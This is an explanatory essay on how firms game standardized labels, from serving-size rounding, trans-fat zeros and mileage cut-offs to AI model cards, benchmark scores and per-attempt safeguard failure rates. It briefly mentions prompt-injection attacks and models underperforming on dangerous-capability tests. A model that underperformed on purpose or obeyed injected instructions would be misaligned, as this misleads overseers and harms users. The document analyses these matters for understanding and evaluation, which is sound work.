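# How firms game the metrics on standardized labels, from food and fund fees to AI model reports

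## What a standardized label reports and what counts as gaming it

A standardized label reports the same items in the same format for every product of a kind, so that buyers can compare them. One example is the Nutrition Facts panel on packaged food in the United States, which Congress required in the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990. Manufacturers had until May 1994 to comply. Fuel-economy stickers on cars and fee tables for investment funds work the same way. Developers of AI models now publish similar documents with test scores for their models, but under much looser rules.

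The panel on an imaginary can of soup lists "Sodium 650 mg". The product's real quality, in this case, is the amount of salt a person takes in by eating the soup. A measurement rule turns the soup into a number by setting the laboratory method, the serving to which the number refers, and the rounding. The number then appears in a field, which is one item on the label. The reader, who may be a shopper, a supermarket's buyer or a health official, uses the field to infer the soup's real quality. Few readers know the measurement rule in any detail. If the can holds two servings and a shopper eats all of it, the shopper takes in 1,300 mg of sodium, even though no figure on the label is false.

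Moorman, Du and Mela (2005), in *The Effect of Standardized Information on Firm Survival and Marketing Strategies*, set out the usual argument for standardized labels. A common format and uniform metrics make products easier to compare, so buyers can choose what suits them and sellers have a reason to improve their products. This argument holds only as long as changes in the metrics reflect changes in quality.

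### Four ways to respond

A soup maker with a high sodium figure can put less salt in the soup, which is a real improvement. It can also game the label by lowering the printed figure, within the rules or at their edge, without lowering the salt as much as readers will infer. It can print a figure it knows to be false, which breaks the rules and is usually fraud. Or it can stop selling the soup.

Gaming a label may mislead a reader as much as a breach does, but it stays within the rules. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 after passing test answers to students to improve a performance rating. A teacher who instead does nothing but drill students for the test breaks no rule, and the scores may rise just as much.

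When the products with the worst figures are withdrawn, the average label on the shelf improves although no product has changed. This is easy to overlook because the withdrawn products are no longer there to measure. Moorman, Du and Mela tracked firms in 49 food categories in US supermarkets from 1991 to 1995, and compared them with firms in 55 non-food categories, which needed no nutrition label. In the two years when the food labels arrived, an average of 21 percent of firms left a food category, up from 13 percent in the two years before. But exits from non-food categories rose at least as much, from 9 to 20 percent, and the label had no detectable effect on exits overall. Firms with small market shares did become more likely to leave, relative to large ones, though that estimate is barely statistically significant, and a firm that leaves one category may do well in another. Moorman and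 colleagues measured market share here, not nutrition, so whether the food products that left had the worst figures is an open question.

The difference between real improvement and gaming is often one of degree. US nursing homes undergo government inspections that feed into public ratings. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, finds that homes respond strongly to the inspection in several core dimensions, but that nearly all the responses drop away as soon as it ends. The improvement was real while it lasted, but a family choosing a home wants to know what care is like during the rest of the year. The ratings still predicted which homes were better than others, but they were a poor guide to a home's absolute quality.

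One can place a case on this scale by dividing the improvement in real quality by the improvement in the reported number. If the sodium figure falls by 200 mg, the ratio is one if people eat 200 mg less sodium and a quarter if they eat 50 mg less. What readers infer also matters, because a small serving size would mislead nobody if every shopper scaled the figures to the amount they eat.

### A simple model of the incentive

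Suppose a firm can spend effort on improving quality, *q*, or on raising only the reported number, *g*. The label shows *q* + *g*, and readers cannot tell the two apart. Each point on the label earns the firm *r* dollars, whether it comes from *q* or *g*.

Suppose quality costs the firm *q*²/2 and gaming costs it *kg*²/2, where *k* is higher when the measurement rule makes gaming harder. The firm maximizes *r*(*q* + *g*) − *q*²/2 − *kg*²/2, which gives *q* = *r* and *g* = *r*/*k*. The share of the label's score that reflects real quality is then *k*/(1 + *k*), which is half if *k* is 1 and nine tenths if *k* is 9. A larger reward increases quality and gaming in the same proportion, so that share does not change and, in this version, the label still does some good.

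The good news depends on the assumption that effort on one task takes nothing away from another. Holmstrom and Milgrom dropped that assumption. They began with the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in order to drill the basic skills on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that, in general, the harder a task is to measure, the weaker the reward should be for any other task that competes with it for the same person's attention.

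In their starkest case, a homeowner hires a contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not how much care goes into it, and without any care the job is worthless. The contractor can shift attention freely between the two and will do a certain amount of work without a bonus. If the homeowner offers even a small bonus for speed, the contractor earns the most by putting all his effort into speed, so care falls to zero. The best contract is therefore a fixed wage with no bonus.

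An employer can follow that advice, but a government that requires a label mostly cannot, because it decides which fields appear while shoppers decide how much to reward firms for each one.

Suppose a soup maker has 97 hours of development time. Buyers benefit equally from a point of salt reduction, which a new label will report, and a point of vegetable quality, which it will not. Improving either trait by *n* points takes *n*² hours, so each point takes longer than the last. Gaming the sodium figure by *n* points also takes *n*² hours. Before the label exists, buyers can taste the vegetables but have only a vague idea of the salt, so a point of vegetable quality earns the firm $45 and a point of salt reduction $20. The firm earns most when its points are in the same ratio as these rewards, so it spends 16 hours on 4 points of salt reduction and 81 hours on 9 points of vegetable quality.

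Once the label is introduced, each point on it earns $54. The firm's best plan is now 6 points of real salt reduction, 6 points of gaming and 5 points of vegetables, which takes 36 + 36 + 25 = 97 hours, the same total as before.

| Points | No label | Label, gaming possible | Label, gaming impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real salt reduction | 4 | 6 | 7.6 |
| Gaming | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Vegetable quality (unreported) | 9 | 5 | 6.3 |
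| Score by the label's rule | 4 | 12 | 7.6 |
| Real quality, both traits | 13 | 11 | 13.9 |

The reported score triples, but real quality falls. Salt reduction gains two points while the vegetables lose four, because the firm spends 36 hours gaming the score. In the last column, the rewards are the same but gaming is impossible, and the label works as its supporters hope. Even without gaming, though, if a label point earned more than about $101, the firm would neglect the vegetables so much that quality would fall below 13.

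Something close to this happened after the US government began publishing report cards on nursing homes. In *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, Lu (2012) found that scores improved on the reported dimensions of care and got worse on the unreported ones. Lu found no evidence that homes had cut the resources they put into quality, which is consistent with homes shifting a fixed amount of effort from unreported to reported care. In testimony to the US Senate, Lu (2023) described a second response to report cards, in which medical providers choose patients who will improve their scores. This is almost pure *g*, since a provider can do it without improving anyone's care.

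When a firm gets the balance between vegetables and salt reduction wrong, its effort still benefits the buyer, whereas gaming benefits no buyer. Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote mostly about that balance and only briefly about manipulation of the measure. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) studies manipulation directly, using a model of machine-learning contests in which people split their effort between creative work, which the organizer wants, and mechanical work, which only inflates the score. Generative AI has made the mechanical work easier, which lowers *k* in the terms used above.

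Goodhart's law describes the general problem. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a pattern in the data tends to break down once the authorities use it to control the outcome. The popular version comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is too strong for labels, because if every soup maker adds the same six points to its score through gaming, the label still ranks the soups correctly.

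Goodhart's law also covers several different mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four. First, choosing the top scorers also means choosing the lucky ones. Second, a relation between the number and the goal may hold in the ordinary range but fail at the extremes. Third, intervening on the number, or on something that links it to the goal, can break the connection between them. Fourth, someone with different aims may exploit the measure. Gaming a label belongs to this last group. In the variant closest to it, a regulator rewards a number, and the firm changes a cause of that number that the regulator had treated as constant, such as the serving size.

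### Labels for AI models

A model report, usually called a "model card" or "system card", is a developer's document on an AI model's properties and test results. Many of its numbers come from benchmarks, which people use to compare models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as several hundred mathematics problems scored by the percentage a model answers correctly. Each part of the soup label has a counterpart here. The real quality is how well the model will do a user's own work. The measurement rule includes the questions, the prompt wording, the tools and computing time allowed, the number of attempts and the scoring method. The field is the score, and the reader may be a company choosing a supplier, an investor or a regulator.

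Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They wanted every released model to come with a one- to two-page record in nine sections, including intended use, metrics, ethical considerations and caveats. They were mainly concerned that a single average can hide failures on particular groups of people. One of their two sample cards covered a program that detects smiles in photographs, and its breakdown by age and sex showed that the program wrongly detected smiles on older men far more often than on other groups.

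The model card standardized nine section headings but left most of the contents to developers, who chose the metrics and test data and only had to give their reasons. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card's usefulness depends on the integrity of whoever creates it. They thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that cards could be standardized enough to prevent misleading results.

The main difference from a food label is still that AI developers can mostly choose what to report and how to measure it, even where the law requires some disclosure of safety risks. A soup maker cannot leave sodium off its panel or invent its own way of measuring it. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models that anyone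 can download. All but two had a model card. The safety information on the cards varied by developer, and a model's popularity did not predict how thorough its card was.

Scores have the same problem. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that developers report inconsistent sets of tests. Even a simple-looking score can need explanation. The score of 0.994 "on MATH" for OpenAI's GPT-5 is its accuracy on a particular 500-problem version of that benchmark, as reported by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In 96.5 percent of cases, the record lacked at least one basic setting that another tester would need to repeat the measurement. For 98.2 percent of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so there was nothing to check it against. Among 181 groups of results in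 which several organizations reported the same measure, about half differed by more than the 5 percent threshold the researchers had set. Different test settings could account for many of those gaps, so they are not a count of cheating, but they show how much scores can vary under the same measurement rule.

AI developers also have an incentive to score well, since *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) points to a correlation between a model's place on public rankings, or leaderboards, and its commercial adoption. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), however, finds no statistically significant evidence that developers optimize for benchmarks or report them strategically. It puts many models on one scale of capability and tests whether they look stronger on benchmarks that leading labs publicize than on the rest. The test is coarse because one public report by one lab was enough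 to count a benchmark as publicized for every lab. Competition for rank also hasn't led all developers to spend their effort alike. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that some have kept distinct profiles of strengths over time, even as the top of the rankings has become crowded.

Firms can improve a reported number in several ways without a matching gain in quality. A food maker can shrink the serving size until the amount per serving rounds to zero. A car maker can adjust a model just enough to pass a cut-off, where a small change in the product causes a large change in the reported value. An investment fund can move charges out of the field that reports fees. Makers of cigarettes, cars and appliances can design products to do well on the test, and AI developers can train models to do well on the benchmark. Almost any firm can run several tests and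 publish only the best result, or choose a comparison that makes its product look good. When a low score is desirable, as in a test for dangerous abilities, an AI developer can try less hard to bring out what the model can do.

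## Small units and rounding to zero

Every amount on a Nutrition Facts panel is per serving, so halving the serving size halves the printed calories, fat and sodium without changing the food. If an amount becomes small enough, the rounding rules turn it into zero.

### How a per-serving number is made

Food makers in the United States must base their serving sizes on reference amounts that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets for each kind of food, such as 30 grams for cookies, 245 grams for soup and one tablespoon for cooking oil. FDA's *Reference amounts customarily consumed per eating occasion* (2025) explains that these amounts come mainly from national surveys of how much people eat at one sitting. They are not advice on how much to eat.

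The maker converts the reference amount into a household measure, such as cups for soup. For food that comes in pieces, the serving is usually a whole number of pieces, and here FDA leaves some room. If one cookie weighs between 50 and 67 percent of the reference amount, the maker may declare either one cookie or two as the serving. The maker then rounds each amount:

| Field | Rounded to the nearest | Zero |
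|---|---|---|
| Calories | 5 up to 50, then 10 | allowed below 5 |
| Fat, including trans fat | 0.5 g up to 5 g, then 1 g | required below 0.5 g |
| Sodium | 5 mg up to 140 mg, then 10 mg | required below 5 mg |
| Sugars | 1 g | allowed below 0.5 g |

Under a special rule for fat, a maker has to print 0.4 grams as 0, even though the nearest half gram is 0.5. Printing the true figure would break the rule.

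This mattered most for trans fat, which raises the risk of heart disease. Its main source was partially hydrogenated oil, a vegetable oil that manufacturers harden with hydrogen. FDA's *Food Labeling* (2003) added a line for trans fat to the panel from January 2006. Suppose a cookie weighs 18 grams, 60 percent of the reference amount, and contains 0.4 grams of trans fat. If the maker declares one cookie as the serving, the label lists 0 g. If the maker declares two, the serving contains 0.8 grams and the label lists 1 g.

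A serving with 0.49 grams of trans fat is labeled as zero, so four servings contain 1.96 grams while the label figures add up to zero. The American Heart Association recommended less than 2 grams a day, according to the Associated Press (2007), and Dariush Mozaffarian of the Harvard School of Public Health told the AP that many people eat two or three servings at a time. Robert Earl of the Grocery Manufacturers Association replied that products labeled zero probably contained far less than half a gram. Both may have been right, since the label shows zero for both 0.01 grams and 0.49 grams.

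FDA justified its half-gram limit by saying that trans fat is hard to measure at low levels and that saturated fat has the same limit. The measurement problem was real. In 1993 FDA allowed the claim "saturated fat free" only if trans fat made up no more than 1 percent of a food's total fat. One commenter pointed out that a cookie with 1.5 grams of fat could contain only 0.015 grams of trans fat, too little to measure accurately. FDA changed the limit to 0.5 grams, more than 30 times the amount allowed in that cookie. The change solved the measurement problem, but it doesn't show that the limit had to be so high. Brazil set its limit for printing zero at 0.2 grams per serving. FDA also proposed a footnote telling shoppers to keep their trans fat intake as low as possible, which would have given them a reason to check the ingredients, but dropped it from the final rule.

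### Sugar-free sugar and fat-free oil

Tic Tac mints are mostly sugar, but the US label on Tic Tac's *Freshmints* lists 0 grams per serving, which is one 0.49-gram mint. Sugar is the first ingredient listed, with a note that it adds a "trivial amount" of sugars. The Indian label on Tic Tac's *Mint*, which has a slightly different recipe, lists 91.4 grams of sugar per 100 grams. At that concentration, a 0.49-gram mint contains about 0.45 grams of sugar, just under the limit for rounding to zero, and a one-ounce pack contains about 26 grams.

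In Canada, a serving of Tic Tacs is four mints, which weigh 2 grams. The Canadian label lists 2 grams of sugar per serving, while the U.S. label lists 0 grams.

The American serving size for Tic Tacs comes from FDA, not the company. The US reference amount for breath mints is 2 grams, so the ordinary rule for food in pieces would also give four Tic Tacs. But a footnote in FDA's table sets the serving at one mint for breath mints of every size.

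Cooking spray gets its zero in the same way. FDA's reference amount for oil is a tablespoon, or about 14 grams, when it comes from a bottle, but a quarter of a gram when it comes from a spray can. H-E-B's supermarket product page, *PAM Original Canola Oil Blend No-Stick Cooking Spray*, lists canola oil as the first ingredient and a quarter-second spray as the serving, with 0 grams of fat and about 558 servings in a six-ounce can. SmartLabel's *No-Stick Cooking Spray, Original, 2 Pack* lists a serving as 0.25 grams and 0 calories. Fat has nine calories per gram, so a serving that is nearly all oil has a little over two calories, which the maker may round down to zero. A cook who sprays for two seconds uses eight servings, with about 2 grams of fat and 18 calories, and the whole can has roughly 1,250 calories.

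Neither zero is likely to do much harm. Two seconds of spray still has far fewer calories than a tablespoon of oil, so the spray is a good choice for a shopper trying to cut down on fat. A zero for trans fat was more serious, because people could eat small amounts in several foods a day, and even a low intake carries some risk.

### How common the zero was

Two surveys from about the same time seem to disagree about how often "0 g trans fat" was untrue. *Prevalence of Partially Hydrogenated Oils in US Packaged Foods, 2012* (Clapp, Curtis and colleagues, 2014) covered 4,340 top-selling products and found partially hydrogenated oil in 391 (9 percent). Of those, 330 (84 percent) listed 0 grams of trans fat, which makes it seem that the label hardly works.

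Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter's *For Most Products, 0 g Trans Fat Really Means Zero* reported the other survey, in which Food Essentials, a food-labeling firm, checked products on store shelves between September 2012 and March 2014. Of the 74,249 products that claimed zero trans fat, 4,610 (6.2 percent) contained partially hydrogenated oil.

The percentages differ because Clapp and colleagues measured the share of products containing the oil that listed zero trans fat, while Food Essentials measured the share of products listing zero that contained the oil. The Food Essentials measure can also be estimated from Clapp and colleagues' data. At least 61 of their 4,340 products listed some trans fat, so at most 4,279 listed zero, and the 330 of those with the oil make up at least 7.7 percent. That is close to 6.2 percent, especially given that one survey covered only top sellers and the other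 a much wider range.

How often a zero is misleading depends on the type of food. In the data from Clapp and colleagues, 68 of the 218 cookie products contained partially hydrogenated oil and listed zero trans fat, while only eight contained the oil and listed any. A zero on a packet of cookies was therefore misleading about a third of the time. Shoppers who relied on the nutrition panel to avoid trans fat could have bought it quite often, although the ingredient list would have shown the oil. Neither survey measured how much trans fat was in the food, which could have been anything from a trace to almost half a gram per serving.

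Brazil's lower limit did not get rid of the problem. *Trans-Fat Labeling in Packaged Foods Sold in Brazil* (de Barros, Proença and colleagues, 2022) reports that almost a third of the foods on sale in two supermarkets in 2013 declared or claimed zero trans fat while listing an ingredient that contained it or might have. That share is probably too high, since most of the suspect ingredients had vague names such as "vegetable fat", which need not mean trans fat. But the vague names also made the ingredient list a poor check on the nutrition panel.

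### How shoppers read a small serving

Mohr, Lichtenstein and Janiszewski (2012), in *The Effect of Marketer-Suggested Serving Size on Consumer Responses*, tested whether shoppers scale the figures on a label to the amount they eat. In three studies, they varied the listed serving size, and with it the calories per serving, while keeping the amount people would eat the same. Smaller listed servings made people expect to feel less guilty about eating the food, and also affected whether they intended to buy it and what they chose.

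The effect was strongest among people who paid the most attention to nutrition. They looked at the calories but not the serving size, while people who cared little about their diet were hardly affected, according to Medical Xpress' *Food nutrition labels influencing health-conscious consumers to choose more calories* (2012). The health-conscious shoppers corrected for serving size only after a warning that manufacturers can manipulate it. Getting more people to read labels would therefore not have helped by itself.

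There is some evidence from real purchases too. *Seduced by the Label* (2016) used sales data on 61 yogurts and cookies whose makers had added voluntary front-of-pack labels. After the labels appeared, sales rose for yogurts with smaller recommended servings but not for cookies, perhaps because cookie buyers already accept that cookies are unhealthy. *Consumer Understanding, Perception and Interpretation of Serving Size Information on Food Labels* (Van der Horst, Bucher and colleagues, 2019) reports that halving the recommended serving raised yogurt sales by 4 percent on average. The effect is modest, but the least healthy products also tended to have the smallest servings.

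### Milo and the borrowed milk

Companies can also improve a number by adding something to the serving. Australia and New Zealand have a voluntary Health Star Rating, which gives packaged foods up to five stars. Nestlé put 4.5 stars on Milo, a chocolate powder that is almost half sugar. It could do so because the rules let companies rate some products "as prepared". According to CHOICE's *The Milo challenge*, Nestlé based the rating on three heaped teaspoons of Milo in 200 milliliters of skim milk, so the rated serving was mostly milk.

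The consumer group CHOICE gave Milo one of its mock awards for bad products. According to CHOICE's *Nestlé Milo* (2016), the powder alone would earn 1.5 stars, and a drink made the way most people make it would earn 2.5. The group also calculated that Milo on vanilla ice cream would earn two stars, more than the powder alone. Consumer NZ's *Health star rating to be removed from Milo powder* reports that most Milo drinkers in its research used standard or full-cream milk.

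Nestlé replied that 4.5 stars was the correct result under the rules, that official dietary guidelines recommend lower-fat milk, and that it wanted people to prepare Milo in the healthiest way. All this may be true, but the rating described a drink that most customers did not make. Rating the dry powder would also have had a drawback, since few people eat it that way. A fair rule would have rated Milo as people usually prepare it, which requires finding out how they do. The New Daily's *Nestle removes Milo's 4.5 health star rating* (2018) reported that Nestlé withdrew the stars in March 2018 while the government reviewed the system, saying it hoped to avoid further confusion. The scheme's rules now generally require food to be rated as sold, with exceptions for products such as powders that need only water.

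### Bigger servings and a second column

The FDA revised its serving rules in May 2016. It updated the reference amounts to match what people were eating and drinking, raising the amount for soft drinks from 8 to 12 fluid ounces and for ice cream from half a cup to two thirds, and lowering the amount for yogurt. It also gave makers less discretion over packages. A package that holds less than twice the reference amount now counts as a single serving. A package that holds two to three times that amount needs a label with two columns, one for a single serving and one for the whole package.

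The imaginary can of soup from the previous section, with two servings of 650 mg of sodium each, would often lose its advantage. A common 15-ounce can holds 425 grams, less than twice the reference amount of 245, so its label must count the whole can as one serving and list 1,300 mg. CU Boulder's *Trying to eat healthy?* (2012) gives the example of a two-ounce, 200-calorie candy bar that might be labeled as two servings of 100 calories. Under today's reference amount of 30 grams for candy, that bar is also one serving.

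Experiments support the second column. Van der Horst and colleagues found that people estimated calories more accurately when the label gave figures both per serving and per container. *Improving the design of nutrition labels to promote healthier food choices* summarizes a trial by Vanderlee and colleagues in which 687 Canadians looked at a bottle of Coca-Cola labeled with calories either per serving or for the whole bottle. Those who saw the whole-bottle figure were more likely to get the total right. Across all groups, more than a third guessed too low.

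Larger servings on labels may, however, lead people to eat more, because many think the serving listed is the amount they ought to eat. In one experiment in the same review, people who saw the new, larger serving sizes took 41 percent more cookies for themselves. Another experiment, with confectionery, found the opposite, so it is unclear whether the change makes people eat more overall. Mohr and colleagues instead proposed figures per gram or per ounce, which would make products easy to compare without suggesting how much to eat. The FDA allows a column per 100 grams but does not require one.

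None of these changes altered the half-gram rule for trans fat, so a label can still list 0 g when a serving contains 0.49 grams. FDA instead removed the main source of hidden trans fat, partially hydrogenated oils. In 2015 it decided that these oils were no longer "generally recognized as safe", and most food makers had to stop adding them by June 2018.

### Failure rates per attempt

AI developers often report how well a safeguard works on a single attempt. Someone who wants to get past it can try many times, just as a person can eat several servings of a food.

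If a safeguard fails with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it fails at least once in *k* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A failure rate of 0.4 percent rounds to 0 percent, but it gives a 33 percent chance of at least one failure over 100 attempts and a 98 percent chance over 1,000.

A zero can also come from a small test. If a safeguard holds in all 100 trials, its true failure rate could still be nearly 3 percent, because a safeguard with that rate would pass all 100 about one time in 20. Like a laboratory test for traces of trans fat, a test this small can miss a low failure rate.

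Real attempts are seldom independent. A model may always refuse one request and always comply with another. Repeating a request then doesn't change the result, and the formula overstates the risk. An attacker who learns from each refusal can succeed more often than the formula predicts. A developer that notices the attempts can end them early by closing the account.

Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 shows how large the difference can be. It includes the security firm Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. The card gives the chance that at least one attack succeeds within 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The last column below applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

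| Attempts | Reported success of attacks | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

Assuming the attempts are independent gives a fair estimate for ten attempts but a poor one for 100, probably because some of the attacker's goals were much harder to reach than others. Still, a reader who saw only the first row would think the model was far safer against a persistent attacker than it was. Printing all three rows serves the same purpose as the second column on a food label.

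Companies report results for different numbers of attempts. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, gives a success rate of 56.8 percent for prompt-injection attacks within ten attempts. It is fairer to compare this with Anthropic's 33.6 percent for ten attempts than with its 4.7 percent for one, though even then the tests may not have been identical. For ordinary harmful requests, both companies mostly report the share of single responses that were safe. This is a sensible measure of what happens when a typical user asks once, but it doesn't show what a determined user can get by trying repeatedly. On tests of ability, companies have the opposite incentive, because a model that gets several tries at each problem will solve more of them.

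### Energy per prompt and price per token

In August 2025 Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.26 milliliters of water and 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, about as much electricity as nine seconds of television. The measurement was broad in some respects, since it included idle machines and data center overhead as well as active AI chips. Google calculated that a narrower measurement would have given 0.10 watt-hours.

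The unit is still small. Half of all prompts use less energy than the median and half use more, so the median doesn't show how much the heaviest prompts use. If nine prompts use 0.2 watt-hours each and a tenth, a long research task, uses 20, the median is 0.2 but the average is about 2.2. Google had a reason to prefer the median, since a few extreme prompts can distort an average, and the median is the better number for someone who wonders about the footprint of one short question. But readers can't use it to work out Gemini's total electricity use, which depends on the average and the number of prompts, and Google published neither. The figure also left out images and video.

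Shaolei Ren, who studies data centers' water use at the University of California, Riverside, and Alex de Vries-Gao, who tracks the energy use of digital technology, told The Verge that Google's water figure left out the water power plants use to generate the electricity. They also faulted the carbon figure for crediting Google's clean energy purchases and not showing the emissions of the local grids.

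Prices have a similar problem with units. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text that is often a little shorter than a word. A buyer cares about the cost of a finished task, which also depends on how many tokens the model uses and how often it succeeds. Each developer decides how its models split text into tokens, so the same page can be more tokens for one model than for another. Developers can therefore define the unit buyers use to compare their products, which FDA no longer lets most food makers do.

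A model with a lower price per token can therefore cost more per task. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it charged $25 per million output tokens, against $15 for its smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic, Opus at a medium setting matched Sonnet's best score on a benchmark of software repairs with 76 percent fewer output tokens. Work that took $15 of output from Sonnet would then take about $6 of output from Opus, not counting the charge for text that the models read.

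If a model completes only half of its tasks, each completed task costs twice as much as an attempt, and someone also has to spend time finding out which tasks failed.

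## Cut-offs: whole-number mileage, efficiency grades and AI risk categories

The half-gram limit for trans fat is a cut-off. Any label that rounds a measurement or sorts products into grades also has cut-offs, as do warning symbols like those on food in Chile. Between two cut-offs, a firm can make its product better or worse without changing the label.

The mileage sticker on new cars in the United States gives city and highway fuel economy in whole miles per gallon (mpg), so a result of 29.49 prints as 29 and 29.50 prints as 30. A maker whose car scores 29.45 can therefore raise the printed figure by a whole mpg with an improvement of only 0.05. If the car scores 29.55, the same improvement doesn't change the sticker, and the maker would have to add 0.95 mpg to raise the printed figure. Rounding therefore rewards small improvements only in cars just below a cut-off, whether or not those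 cars are cheap to improve or use a lot of fuel.

### Counting cars on either side

If makers respond to these cut-offs, there should be too many cars just above them and too few just below, which economists call bunching. Sallee and Slemrod looked for this bunching in test results from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in *Car Notches*, a 2010 working paper published in a journal in 2012. Shoppers normally see only the rounded ratings, but EPA also releases data files that can be used to calculate the unrounded ones. Sallee and Slemrod had usable files for 1978 to 1983 and for 1998 to 2007. They counted an engine once if it appeared in several models with the same rating.

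Their test treats each car with a rating ending in .4 or .5 as a coin toss. There is no obvious engineering reason for .5 to be more common, so about half of these ratings should end in .5.

| Rating | Cars near a cut-off | Expected just above | Actually just above |
|---|---|---|---|
| City, all makers | 1,382 | 691 | 742 |
| City, Chrysler, Ford and General Motors | 464 | 232 | 296 |
| Highway, all makers | 1,424 | 712 | 791 |
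| Highway, Chrysler, Ford and General Motors | 492 | 246 | 290 |

Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one in the first row about six times in a thousand, and the other gaps far less often. The coin-toss assumption could be slightly wrong. If cars become more common as mileage rises, there will be more at .5 than at .4 even without gaming. Sallee and Slemrod therefore fitted a smooth curve to the whole distribution, leaving out the cars next to the cut-offs, to predict how many cars should lie on each side. This changed the expected numbers by fewer than three cars.

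Subtracting the three big US makers from the totals leaves 918 city ratings near a cut-off, 446 of them just above it. That is slightly less than half, so the whole excess in city ratings came from the big three. The other makers had a small excess in highway ratings, with 501 of 932 just above a cut-off. Sallee and Slemrod suggest that the American firms had more to gain, because they sold more of their cars in the United States, and more practice at fine-tuning mileage, because they often had to do it to meet federal fleet standards.

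If a carmaker learns late in development that a car is just short of a cut-off, it can still fit lighter parts or different tires, use lower-friction oil, add panels that smooth the airflow under the car, or reprogram the transmission. Repeating the test in the hope of a better result helps less, because makers have to report every valid test and average the results.

Most of these changes save real fuel. A car that goes from 29.4 to 29.5 mpg is slightly more efficient, so bunching alone doesn't prove that anyone deceived buyers. But a buyer who sees 30 on one sticker and 29 on another will probably infer that the cars differ by about 1 mpg. If the maker added only 0.1 mpg, the reported improvement is ten times the real one.

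### What the steps cost in a tax

The US Gas Guzzler Tax on new cars with very low fuel economy also changes in steps. A car rated 14.5 mpg owes $4,500, while one rated 14.4 owes $5,400. Among taxed cars from 1991 to 2009 with ratings right next to a step, Sallee and Slemrod found 150 of 249 on the lower-tax side, against an expected 124.5. The pattern did not appear in light trucks, which are exempt, or in cars efficient enough to avoid the tax, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of engineering.

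The step at 22.5 mpg, where the tax ends, had the largest effect. 82 percent of the cars within one mpg of it were above it, compared with a predicted 57 percent. Crossing that step saved $1,000, and Sallee and Slemrod suggest that carmakers also wanted to keep their cars from being officially called gas guzzlers.

A policy change in Canada came closer to an experiment. In March 2007 the government announced taxes and rebates with similar steps, apparently surprising carmakers. Sallee and Slemrod compared 2007 models, designed before the announcement, with the 2008 versions. Among models that had been slightly short of a better bracket and whose fuel use then changed, 26 ended up at the cut-off or just past it, and only three ended up just short.

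Sallee and Slemrod also estimated what the steps in the US tax cost society. On average, the tax falls by about $800 for each extra mile per gallon, and they assumed that each extra mile per gallon is worth the same amount to everyone other than the car's owner, for instance through cleaner air. An improvement of 0.1 mpg is then worth $80. But if a car is 0.1 mpg short of a step, that improvement saves $800 in tax, so the maker will spend up to $800 on it.

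Many makers will need to spend less than that. If their costs are spread evenly between zero and $800, the average is $400. A car that moves by 0.1 mpg produces $80 of benefit, so society loses $320. A car that moves by 0.2 mpg produces $160 of benefit, so the loss is $240. If no car moved by more than 0.2 mpg, the bunching implies that a little over 1 percent of taxed cars moved by 0.1 mpg and almost 3 percent by 0.2 mpg. Averaged over all taxed cars, the loss is about $10.50 per car.

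If the tax had fallen smoothly, by $80 for every tenth of a mile per gallon, makers would have had the same incentive to raise a car's mileage whatever its current mileage. They would have made only the changes that were worth more than they cost, for a gain of about $2.70 per car.

These figures cover only late adjustments, not any effect of the tax on which cars manufacturers design. They also depend on the $800, although an extra mile per gallon would have to be worth almost $2,400 before the adjustments paid off. Steps may also be easier to administer and to notice than a smooth schedule, an advantage Sallee and Slemrod did not try to value.

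The same calculation can't be done for the mileage sticker, because nobody sets a price for one more printed mile per gallon. Sallee and Slemrod compared bunching in the two systems and estimated that buyers valued the extra printed mile per gallon at roughly $400 to $750, but they warned that the estimate was very uncertain.

### Refrigerators that just qualify

A label with a single cut-off gives firms even less reason to exceed it. Energy Star is a voluntary US label for products that use a set percentage less energy than the legal maximum. Houde (2022), in *Bunching with the Stars*, found that most refrigerator models on sale in the United States from 2003 just met either the legal limit or the Energy Star requirement, and few were more efficient than Energy Star required.

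The clusters shifted when the government changed the cut-off. To qualify, a refrigerator had to use 10 percent less electricity than the legal maximum until 2004, then 15 percent less, and from April 2008, 20 percent less. EPA usually announced a change a year ahead. During that year, manufacturers brought out models that met the new requirement, and once it took effect, they dropped the ones that no longer qualified.

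This is mostly real improvement, since a refrigerator that uses 20 percent less electricity saves its owner money. But some shoppers look only for the star and ignore the mandatory label, which estimates running costs. To them, a refrigerator that beats the requirement by a wide margin looks the same as one that barely meets it, so the star can discourage makers from offering very efficient models. Makers might also hold back improvements so that the government doesn't tighten the requirement, though Houde raises this only as a possibility.

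Firms benefit from the Energy Star label. Houde found that certified refrigerators sold for 1 to 6 percent more, and that shoppers who relied on the label were willing to pay far more for it than they were likely to save on energy.

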